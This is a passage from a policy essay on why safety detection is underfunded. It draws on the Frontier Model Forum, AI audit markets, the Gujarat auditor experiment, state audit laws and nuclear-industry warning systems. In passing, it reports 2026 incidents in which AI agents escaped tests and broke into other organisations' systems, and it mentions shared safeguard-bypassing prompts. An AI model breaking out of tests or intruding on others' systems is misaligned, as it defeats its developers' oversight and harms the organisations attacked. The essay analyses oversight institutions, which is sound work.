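Within weeks, the Linux Foundation set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative to support neglected software of this kind. About a dozen large companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. The money soon paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers.

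Heartbleed is a clear case of companies paying for detection only after a costly failure, but free riding can't fully explain the delay. After April 2014, a company could still have let others pay, yet a dozen contributed. They now knew how little support OpenSSL had and what a flaw in it could cost them. The joint scheme probably also helped, because each company could see the others paying.

### Responsible Care

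The chemical industry tried to solve a similar problem with a code of conduct. A gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984 and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988, the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that committed members to better safety and environmental practices. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside checks, and the association did not expel companies that fell short.

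In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared the toxic emissions of chemical firms inside and outside the programme and found that members improved no faster than non-members. They attributed this to opportunism, since a company could enjoy the programme's reputation without doing the work. A code without inspections or penalties is poorly suited to a weakest-link problem because it does nothing about the weakest member. American nuclear operators took a stricter approach, setting up a body that inspects its members' plants.

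Companies did get some benefit from Responsible Care. Michael Barnett and Andrew King reported in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company reduced the share prices of others, and that this spillover shrank after the programme began. They treat the industry's reputation as a commons, which every company relies on and any one of them can damage.

Taken together, the two results suggest that investors seem to have been reassured by a programme that did not speed up improvement in emissions. The programme may still have reduced the risk of accidents, and investors may also have expected it to head off stricter regulation. Similarly, a shared reputation gives AI developers a reason to form a safety body, but not necessarily one that checks its members' work.

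### The Frontier Model Forum

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of safety work, and show a clear intention to contribute. These six companies held all the seats on its board, so xAI and Chinese developers had none.

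The Forum's operating revenue was $2m in the 2024 financial year and $3m in 2025. Even if the members supplied all of the 2025 revenue, they gave an average of only $500,000 each. A separate $12m AI Safety Fund, financed by the four founders and several philanthropies, awarded $4m to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2m to 11 in its second. These sums are small for such large companies, but they don't prove that the members are free riding, because much of the cost of sharing information is the time of the members' own staff, which does not appear in the Forum's accounts.

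In March 2025, the members signed an agreement to share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as prompts that get a model past its safeguards
- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- worrying capabilities, including those related to biological weapons, cyberattacks and models acting autonomously

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members had shared collections of such prompts, security flaws and improved safety protocols. Sharing is voluntary and confidential. The update does not give the number of items or identify who supplied them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a few members do most of the sharing.

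The agreement is also not an incident-reporting system. In its slides for the May 2026 NIST workshop, the Forum describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for collective learning, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. An agent's escape from a test could count as a worrying capability under the agreement, but members do not have to report it.

All four developers whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 were members. Yet Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that going public spread the warning more effectively than the private channel. However, a company can't share a failure it hasn't found, so the members may have had little to share through the channel.

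Members cooperate more readily when each stands to gain. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models. Such copying takes business from each company, and reporting an outsider's attack is less embarrassing for a company than reporting what its own agents did.

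The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. They would benefit without paying dues, which is a sort of free riding. But members may be wise to tolerate it where safety depends on the least careful developer, since that developer could well be outside the Forum.

### Coordination and benchmarks as public goods

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the theory of public goods to one part of AI detection, the capacity of developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and governments to act together once something has gone wrong. All of them benefit from that capacity, but the burden falls on whoever has to slow development, restrict a product or keep staff on standby. Mengesha expects some to free ride and others to hold out. Companies may also prefer to keep their plans vague so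 that they have more room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

Uncertainty about how much monitoring would prevent an AI disaster makes free riding worse. Mengesha cites experiments in which groups had to contribute enough money to avert a simulated climate disaster. When players did not know how much was enough, cooperation collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate.

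Mengesha proposes a public registry in which companies and agencies file their plans for specified emergencies in advance, including the triggers for each response and the resources they would commit. This could be enough in the game with two equilibria, because a developer would learn that others intended to act. It would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, since a company could file a plan and ignore it, so the proposal includes bonds that companies would forfeit if they failed to act. Other industries built such arrangements over decades, often after a disaster, and Mengesha argues that the AI industry should not wait for one.

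In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) make a similar argument about benchmarks. A test question is informative when some leading models fail it and others don't. As models improve, they all answer the easier questions correctly. Some questions also leak into their training data. Someone has to keep writing harder ones, which requires increasingly scarce experts. Models outperformed people on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark, less than 18 months after its release.

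In Esposito and Zhang's model, a private producer captures only a fraction α of a benchmark's value to society, so it invests too little. If the value grows with the square root of spending, the producer invests α² of the ideal amount. A producer that captures a quarter of the value would spend $6.25m when the ideal is $100m. The model assumes that α is below 1 but does not establish how far below, so it predicts a shortfall without showing how large it is.

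Joint funding can supply some of what is missing. The AI Safety Fund paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it. Publishing a benchmark's questions would make it easier to share, but the benchmark would lose its usefulness sooner, so Esposito and Zhang favour protected questions, open procedures and sustained public or quasi-public funding.

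### Racing for market share

Free riding and racing both lead companies to spend too little on safety, but for different reasons. A free rider welcomes its rivals' safety work because it shares the benefit, while a company in a race welcomes it because the work slows its rivals down. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) accordingly treats the two as separate problems, though it notes that failures to cooperate often result from competitive pressure.

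When companies race to release models, assuring each that the other will monitor may no longer be enough to make both do it. In the example of the two developers with $19m monitoring systems, suppose a company that skips monitoring while its rival monitors can release its model sooner and take $2m of the rival's profit. If B monitors, A's expected cost without monitoring falls from $20m to $18m, which is less than the $19m it would pay to monitor. If B doesn't monitor, A's expected cost with monitoring rises from $29m to $31m, compared with $28m without it. A therefore skips monitoring whatever B does, and B does the same. Each is back to an expected cost of $28m, and neither can believe the other's promise to monitor.

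Racing also makes companies more reluctant to share what they find. A full account of how an agent escaped may reveal how its developer trains models, which could help a rival catch up. This goes beyond ordinary free riding, in which a company contributes too little to a common pool, because racing gives the company a reason to withhold useful findings even when sharing them takes no money or effort.

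A shared benchmark or database of past incidents doesn't delay anyone's release, so the main problem is who pays for it. Racing is the larger problem when a developer stops a training run to investigate an alert, because the pause gives other developers time to get ahead and may do little for their safety.

Competition does not always reduce safety. Companies may compete to be safer when customers can tell safe products from unsafe ones, as in Tsoy's model. Grey and Segerie point out that drug companies compete intensely but rarely by cutting safety tests, because regulators can reject a drug, injured patients can sue, and doctors prefer products with a good record.

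The remedies differ as well. A levy would pay for a shared reporting body, but a developer that paid it could still gain by rushing its next model. A rule that made every developer pause a test after a serious alert would remove much of the advantage of continuing, if regulators could check compliance, but it would not raise the $60m.

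## The market for independent audits

A rule that every developer must pause a test after a serious alert works only if outsiders can check that developers comply. Customers, investors and governments all have reasons to want such checks, and several organisations would like to sell them. But the company being audited usually pays for the audit and has the most to lose from an honest report, so the market alone does not produce good audits.

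### Why a careful auditor loses business

Thousands of customers and investors could use the same audit report, so each would rather somebody else paid for it. The audited company therefore tends to commission the audit itself. It chooses the auditor, agrees the fee, decides what the auditor may see, and can hire someone else the following year. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI developers that let outsiders see confidential information usually negotiate a separate contract each time, and the public rarely sees the terms. These developers can also strongly influence when an assessment takes place, what it covers and what gets published.

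Suppose a clean report would bring a developer $10m in new business, and a critical one would bring nothing. A careful auditor charges $4m and finds a serious fault in half of its audits, while a cursory auditor charges $1m and finds one in a tenth of its audits. If customers can't tell the two auditors' reports apart, the developer expects to gain $1m from the careful audit (half of $10m, minus $4m) and $8m from the cursory one.

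If customers could tell the two auditors apart, they might value a clean report at $20m from the careful auditor and at nothing from the cursory one. The developer could then expect to gain $6m from the careful audit and would lose $1m on the cursory one. But outsiders usually see only a summary, and a fault that the auditor missed may not cause a failure for years. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using second-hand cars. When buyers cannot judge quality, sellers of good cars cannot get a fair price and leave the market.

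A developer that wants to know its weaknesses can still hire careful testers and keep their findings private. The market may therefore work well for confidential advice but badly for public assurance.

Reputation offers some protection against lax audits, because an auditor that misses a scandal can lose its other clients, as Arthur Andersen did after approving Enron's accounts. Some companies will also buy a good audit to stand out, and many American companies had their accounts audited before a 1933 law required it of those selling new shares. But there are few frontier developers, so an auditor with five of them as clients could lose a fifth of its income by upsetting one, whereas its reputation suffers only if somebody later discovers what it missed.

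### Why there are too few auditors

An AI audit requires specialists in machine learning, cybersecurity and corporate governance, many of whom could work for a developer instead. To justify training specialists, an audit firm needs to expect several years of work for them. When audits are voluntary, a developer can cancel next year's audit if it is short of time or money, so training auditors is a risky investment.

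Governments hesitate to require an audit that hardly anyone can carry out, while auditors wait for a legal requirement before entering the market. A law that takes effect a year or two after it passes can break this deadlock by giving auditors reason to expect demand. However, it can't guarantee that the auditors will be competent, and if they remain scarce, developers will have to accept whoever is available.

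### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factory audits. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, plants in the state with high potential to pollute had been required to file an environmental audit every year. The plants in the study hired and paid private firms to do these audits. The system had safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

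Even so, plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly. Auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements. The regulator trusted their reports so little that it barely reviewed them.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in two regions that were subject to these private audits. Most were textile factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 plants for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

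1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. Auditors received a fixed fee of about $900 from a central pool, not from the plant.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges were not competing for the same audits.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the colleges'. The more accurate half earned about $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned about $700.

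Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, which showed how inaccurate ordinary audits were. For dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, but the colleges found 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

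Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly at the plants under the new system. Their skills and general honesty were the same in both places, so the improvement came from their incentives.

The plants also became cleaner. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary) lower at the plants under the new system. Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The dirtiest plants accounted for much of the improvement, which fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

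The evidence that auditors became more honest is stronger than the evidence that pollution fell. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system strongly influenced the pollution estimate, which shrinks to about 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the most extreme 1% of readings. The researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine, but the size of the reduction remains uncertain.

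Duflo and colleagues introduced the first three changes together, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that it helped. But the pay began at the same time for all the plants in the new system, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison. The researchers argue that the parts depend on one another. A generous fee achieves little if nobody checks the work, and checks achieve less if a plant can still reward a lenient auditor by hiring it again.

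### What carries over to AI

Certification, a limit on consecutive years and the threat of disqualification did not keep auditors honest in Gujarat while plants still chose and paid them. Similar safeguards are likely to be insufficient for AI if developers choose and pay their auditors, because the problem comes from the auditor's incentives more than from the thing audited.

Back-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard measurement method, so a second team can take the same reading. An AI auditor might have to judge whether a company's monitoring is adequate, and two competent auditors could honestly disagree. It is then hard to pay auditors for accuracy, because there is no agreed right answer to check theirs against.

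One alternative is to test auditors on planted faults. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by David Rahman in which an inspector's employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. A regulator could ask auditors to examine a test system with known weaknesses and give more work to those who found them. This would measure auditors' skill better than their honesty, because an auditor could do well on the test and still be lenient with a paying client.

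Random assignment also works best in a large market. Dozens of audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. Frontier AI has only a few large developers and few qualified auditors, some of whom have worked for or with the companies they might examine. A regulator could still choose each developer's auditor, but with so few candidates, personal ties would be harder to avoid.

The Gujarat regulator could also act on what it learned. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once as a penalty. Without the threat of such penalties, honest reports would probably not have reduced pollution. An AI audit that goes to an agency with little power to intervene may produce better information without changing how the developer behaves.

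The researchers raised the money themselves, so the experiment also leaves open who should fund a permanent pool. For AI, the money could come from a compulsory levy on developers. Developers would still pay for audits, but they could not withhold payment from an auditor who criticised them.

### What an AI audit can now establish

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. As the level rises, auditors rely less on what the company tells them, and the audit's scope widens from mainly a particular system to the whole organisation.

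| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Limited assurance that relies heavily on the company's information | The best of existing practice; proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More access to non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| 3 | Greater confidence than level 2, with fewer assumptions | Not yet feasible |
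| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Level 4 would matter most if a developer were hiding failures, but nobody yet knows how to provide it. At level 1, an auditor can check a developer's evidence but has limited ability to find what the developer left out.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties, developers to accept standard terms so that they can't shop for a lenient auditor, and staff to wait before moving between auditors and developers. They also call for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay, and for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. Several of the co-authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from more demand for audits, though the oversight they propose would also make their own work harder.

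The July 2026 breach showed how dependent an outside examiner can be on the company it examines. METR's investigation used about $400,000 worth of AI model access, which OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. The investigators used a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that this softened METR's findings, but an investigator that cannot afford to work without the company's help is in a weak position if the company objects to its questions.

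### When governments should do the work

Governments can avoid the problem of payment by employing the auditors themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) examined nine American auditing systems to see where the government does this. The nine included systems for aircraft certification, medical software, company accounts, radio devices, and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants.

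The study divides an audit into designing the test, collecting evidence and judging it. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises them. Public bodies tended to do more where a failure could badly harm outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, claims were expensive to verify, and the information was sensitive. They also did more in industries dominated by a few companies.

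Frontier AI meets all these conditions, at least for its most dangerous capabilities. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies run safety-critical tests themselves, especially those that need access to a model's inner workings. Under public supervision, private firms could audit a company's governance and security and run tests that need only a model's inputs and outputs. Public budgets and industry fees would fund the work, and a large jurisdiction such as the United States might need hundreds of staff.

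Stein and colleagues describe what governments do in nine cases, but they did not measure how well any of the systems detected failures, and they call their staffing estimates rough. Government auditors can also be pressured, since a ministry that wants a strong domestic AI industry may not welcome a damaging report. The recommendation is still reasonable for tests involving state secrets, such as those on nuclear weapons, because a government is unlikely to share the necessary knowledge with a private auditor.

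Auditors need standards to audit against. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), David Manheim and colleagues argue that just writing more standards could do harm, because AI changes quickly and companies could choose among inconsistent or outdated rules. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising the standards and audit methods, as comparable bodies do in other industries. Such a board would make it harder for a developer to choose a lenient standard, but it would need protection from the influence of the companies whose expertise it relied on.

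### What Illinois and California require

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, this made Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers. On 9 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills that regulate AI auditors but do not require anyone to hire one.

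| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From when | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500m | Hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted report | 1 January 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | Set criteria for recognising expert auditors, whom companies may choose to hire | 1 January 2028, since moved to 1 May 2027 | The company that wants the assessment |
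| California AB 1405 | Anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | Register and follow rules on independence | 1 January 2029, with the registry due to open in 2027 | Auditors pay a registration fee |

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied and assesses its internal controls. The auditor may see any material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require it to work on the premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the state.

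Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from making the fee depend on the result. These rules prevent the developer from openly buying a clean report. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the audit clause does not stop it from switching to a more lenient auditor the following year. The clause also does not limit how long an auditor may serve one client or require anyone to repeat part of the auditor's work. In these respects, Illinois has fewer safeguards than Gujarat had before the experiment.

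A developer that fails to get the audit faces a fine of up to $1m for a first violation and up to $3m for later ones. METR's investigation of a single incident used $400,000 in model access alone, so a thorough annual audit of a whole company could cost more than the first fine. But people would notice the missing report, and a large developer might care more about the embarrassment than the money.

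Illinois already requires large developers to pay the state's emergency management agency their share of the cost of administering the act. Legislators could extend that fee to create a central pool for audits and let the agency choose the auditors, which would bring the system much closer to the one that worked in Gujarat.

In California, auditors can apply for state recognition as an "independent verification organisation". Under the law, whose text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may accept payment from the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates and regardless of the result. The state must develop procedures for suspending auditors that have conflicts of interest or misrepresent their findings. It must also set up working groups of AI safety experts, engineers from competing AI companies and others to work on standards. These groups resemble the standards board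 that Manheim and colleagues proposed, although the law does not make them permanent.

AB 1405 requires auditors to register if they check AI systems for compliance with state law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), they may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, and the public can report their misconduct. Mondaq adds that an auditor may not assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject matter at the client within the previous 12 months.

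Newsom's executive order of 18 September brought the deadlines forward. The state now has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for recognising expert auditors. Mondaq's account gives both 1 May and 1 December 2027 as the deadline for opening the registry, but either would be more than a year earlier than the original deadline. In the same order, Newsom asked officials to study placing recognised auditors inside frontier developers' offices.

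Illinois and California have approached the shortage of auditors differently. Illinois guarantees demand for audits but has no system for licensing auditors, and it tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which hardly exist yet for frontier AI. California will certify auditors, which could also help Illinois if developers there hire them, but it does not guarantee them any customers. Virginia may also start licensing AI auditors, since its legislature has ordered a study of the idea, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

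Illinois is evidence against the claim that detection grows only after a costly incident. Its legislators required audits before the July breach happened and before most of the year's other incidents were known. But they put off the first audit by almost 18 months. The Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, a local news report, says they moved a key date from 2027 to 2028 and clarified the audit terms while addressing concerns from Anthropic and others.

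California's case is more mixed. Legislators introduced both of its bills in 2025 and passed them after the breach, and the governor sped them up within days of signing them. The incidents seem to have made California act faster, but it had already started building a system for auditors.

### Do audits give false comfort?

A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors reported that nearly 85% of readings were within the limit, when the true figure was 56%. Anyone who believed the reports would have thought violations were about a third as common as they were.

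AI audits could also mislead people. The Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote. A company with vague promises may pass more easily than one with demanding promises, even if the company with vague promises is less safe.

California's SB 813 could create demand for lenient audits. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, the bill makes it relevant, though not conclusive, that the company was audited. Mondaq suggests that courts may treat the audit as a reason for leniency. A developer that wants an audit mainly to show a judge has little reason to hire the auditor most likely to find a fault.

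Supporters of audits can reply that without them, the public has to rely on what companies say about themselves. Assurance levels are meant to prevent misplaced trust by showing how deeply the auditor looked. A level 1 report that openly relies on the company's own information is less likely to mislead than a simple pass.

The Gujarat figures also show how much the rules affect the accuracy of audits. If auditors never failed a reading that was within the limit, a reported pass was correct about 66% of the time under the old system (56 out of 85) and about 92% of the time under the new one. The new reports were accurate enough for the regulator to use, whereas the old ones were only slightly more informative than assuming that every reading was within the limit.

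The objection is therefore strong against audits in which the company picks the auditor and nobody checks the work, which is roughly what Illinois has required, but much weaker against audits in general. Regulators could reduce the danger by having a second team repeat some audits and publishing how often it reached a different conclusion. Outsiders would then have some idea of how far to trust a clean report, and careful auditors could prove that they deserved a higher fee.

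## Early warnings that had nowhere to go: nuclear power and aviation

An engineer who finds a fault can prevent an accident only if the finding reaches somebody who can act on it. Before the worst accident at an American nuclear power plant, at least four people had warned about the mistake its operators later made. Before an airliner hit a mountain near Washington in 1974, pilots from another airline had narrowly avoided the same accident and told their employer. Neither the plant's operators nor the airliner's crew received these warnings.

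### The valve at Davis-Besse

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the reactor's cooling water under enough pressure to stop it boiling. It was supposed to release excess pressure and then close. While it stayed open, the reactor lost cooling water.

The position of the leak made it confusing. Pressure in the reactor fell, but the water level in the pressurizer rose because water was surging up towards the open valve. The operators apparently took the high level to mean that the reactor had plenty of water, and they interfered with the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Their mistake did no serious harm because the plant was running at only 9% of full power and, about 20 minutes after the valve stuck, they closed a second valve that stopped the leak.

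Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both investigated the incident. Neither told other plants what their operators should do if the same thing happened there. In *The Need For Change* (1979), the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, traced the warnings that followed the incident.

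| Who gave the warning | When | What they warned about | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An NRC official | January 1978 | Operators were likely to make this mistake | The NRC did not notify the plants |
| A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox | About February 1978 | At full power, the same event could uncover the reactor's core | The company issued no new instructions |
| An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power company | April 1978 | Rising water level and falling pressure could mislead operators | Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to reply and did not tell its customers |
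| An NRC inspector | 1978 | Operators at Davis-Besse had cut off the emergency water | Nothing for five months, until he went to two of the NRC's commissioners |

The Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. A colleague asked whether the proposed instructions might cause a different problem, and nobody resolved the question before the accident. The NRC inspector did not meet the two commissioners until one week before the accident.

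At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, in another reactor designed by Babcock & Wilcox. This one was running at close to full power. The valve had stuck open there a year earlier, and the plant's owners had then installed an indicator light. But the light showed only that the controls had sent a signal to close the valve, not that it had closed. The operators trusted the light and, like their counterparts in Ohio, saw the water level rising and cut back the emergency pumps, from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.

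The leak went on for more than two hours, and much of the core was damaged. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have survived, even with the valve open, if the operators had left the pumps alone. Very little radiation escaped, and the commission expected few or no extra cancers. But it estimated that the accident would cost between $1bn and $1.86bn, on the optimistic assumption that the owners could repair the reactor, which they never restarted.

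### Plenty of reports, few readers

Nuclear plants had to report important incidents to the NRC, which had accumulated a vast number of these reports. But the Kemeny Commission found that nobody at the agency reviewed them systematically or looked for patterns, so the NRC relied on individual staff to remember past events and spot problems that several plants shared.

The reports could also be misleading. The NRC's published description of the Davis-Besse incident listed it under "valve malfunction" and left out that operators had interrupted the emergency water. An engineer at another plant who read it carefully would not have learned about the operators' mistake.

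Warnings could also stall at the plants that received them. At Three Mile Island, the analysts who screened reports from other plants had no nuclear background, and nobody had told them how to screen them. Summaries sometimes took months to reach the right people. The training department held one two-hour class a year on what had happened elsewhere.

Money probably made matters worse. The commission noted that plant owners and suppliers often had a strong financial reason not to evaluate and report safety problems, because a report could lead to stricter rules and it was unclear which of them would pay for the changes. This incentive resembles the one AI developers have not to look for failures, but it cannot explain why the NRC's own staff could not get their warnings heard.

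The commission said the system lacked "closure". People raised safety issues and sometimes studied them, but nobody had to carry them through to a decision or make sure the operators heard about it.

The part of detection that should have passed warnings on to plants was clearly under-built. Several people had identified this danger before the accident, partly independently of each other, and clear instructions to a handful of similar plants would have cost almost nothing compared with $1bn. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing such an accident would have justified spending up to $1m to send the warning. The NRC could not have acted on every memo with equal urgency, but that is a weak defence for failing to act on this one.

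### Two new institutions

The NRC moved quickly after the accident. In July 1979, its commissioners approved an office to analyse operating data from the plants, and an interim version opened in October, the same month the Kemeny Commission reported. According to the NRC, the office was meant to find significant safety problems "or their precursors" and recommend action to the rest of the agency. It was independent of the NRC's other offices, and its first director was Carl Michelson, the Tennessee Valley Authority engineer whose analysis had gone unheeded.

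The plant owners also acted before the commission had finished. In 1979, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a private body that inspects its members' plants and shares what it learns. The commission suggested that INPO might set safety standards for the industry, evaluate plants independently, and help circulate operating experience. In *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #9* (2013), Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, traces the industry's greater interest in such experience to the accident.

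INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation. A team that includes experienced staff from other companies' plants spends a couple of weeks on site, watching people work and looking for weaknesses as well as practices worth copying. INPO then gives the plant a numerical rating, with 1 the best. It keeps the results confidential, and it usually shares lessons with other plants without naming the plant they came from.

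This arrangement avoids some of the problems with audits that companies commission for themselves. Members fund INPO collectively, so a plant cannot choose a more lenient inspector. Inspectors who work at other plants know how a plant really runs and can learn something useful for their own. But outsiders have to take much of this on trust, because they can't read the evaluations.

GAO, Congress's audit agency, found in 1991 that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had access to evaluations by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and saw no evidence that the NRC used them in place of its own inspections. In some cases, though, the NRC had not issued a warning after finding that INPO had already alerted the industry.

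### Why the members did not free ride

A company could in principle have paid its dues to INPO, read the lessons from other companies and ignored INPO's advice about its own plants. Companies often treat voluntary codes this way, as happened with the Responsible Care programme in the chemical industry. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO from the inside, explained why INPO did better.

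After Three Mile Island, nuclear plant owners believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power everywhere, so each company's investment depended on the least careful company. The accident had already affected other owners on a smaller scale, since the NRC had other Babcock & Wilcox reactors shut down for changes in the weeks that followed. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* cites the industry's recognition that one company's actions affect all of them as a reason it gave INPO the authority to put pressure on individual members.

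Insurance tied the companies together as well. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if the damages from an accident exceed the private insurance, every reactor owner must help pay the rest. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear policy, argues that this made the plants one another's insurers and turned their shared risk into a "suicide pact". But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5m per reactor for each accident, and private insurance was enough to cover the public's claims from Three Mile Island. The owners' fear of losing all their plants was probably the stronger motive.

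Insurance may do more to enforce membership. Devanney says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant that did not belong to INPO, and INPO's ratings reportedly affect the premiums owners pay to the industry's mutual insurer. A poor rating could therefore cost a company money as well as embarrass its chief executive.

Rees describes an annual meeting at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives how each company's plants had scored. The public did not see the ratings, but poor ones caused considerable embarrassment because chief executives cared what their peers thought. Claims Journal (2010) also attributes INPO's influence more to the involvement of top executives and to harsh but private reviews than to fines or public exposure.

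INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little in response. In March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote to the company's board, blaming its senior management, and the two top executives soon left. Rees saw the regulator as essential to INPO's power, because a company that ignored its peers knew that the NRC might step in. The case suggests that private inspectors can find a problem early but still need a public authority to get it fixed.

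### How much INPO helped

Improved plant reliability, the usual evidence for INPO's success, is imperfect evidence. American reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and over 90% of the time in the three years to 2010, according to Claims Journal. The figure was only about 66% in 1990, when INPO was ten years old, so most of the improvement came later. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram reported in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation, which put many plants in the hands of companies that specialised in running them, had raised operating performance by about 10%. Running time is also only loosely related to safety, since a company can keep running a reactor that ought to be shut down.

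The accident record looks better since Three Mile Island, but it is weak evidence that plants became safer. American plants had run for a little over 400 reactor-years before that accident, and they have run for more than 4,000 since without another meltdown. If the risk per reactor-year had never changed, the chance that a single accident in 4,400 reactor-years would fall within the first 400 would be 400/4,400, or about 9%. An improvement is therefore likely but far from proven, and the record does not separate INPO's contribution from that of the NRC, better training or better equipment.

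Smaller failures are more informative because there are so many of them. A typical American reactor had several unplanned emergency shutdowns a year in 1980 and fewer than one a year by the late 1990s. Sharing operating experience should reduce such shutdowns, although other causes could have contributed. I would guess that INPO helped a good deal, mainly because its methods fit the failures that the Kemeny Commission had found, but nobody has measured how much. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Jeff Place of INPO gives most of the credit to the staff who run the plants.

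The new arrangements did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck, discovered that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor. Only a steel liner about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised water. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though both INPO and the NRC inspected the plant.

INPO is facing the free-rider problem again. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several nuclear startups are reluctant to join. A startup that has not yet built a reactor has less to lose from an accident at someone else's plant, and its designs may have little in common with the large plants that INPO's inspectors know. If enough startups stay out, that will suggest the original members cooperated partly because they were so alike.

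### The approach to Dulles

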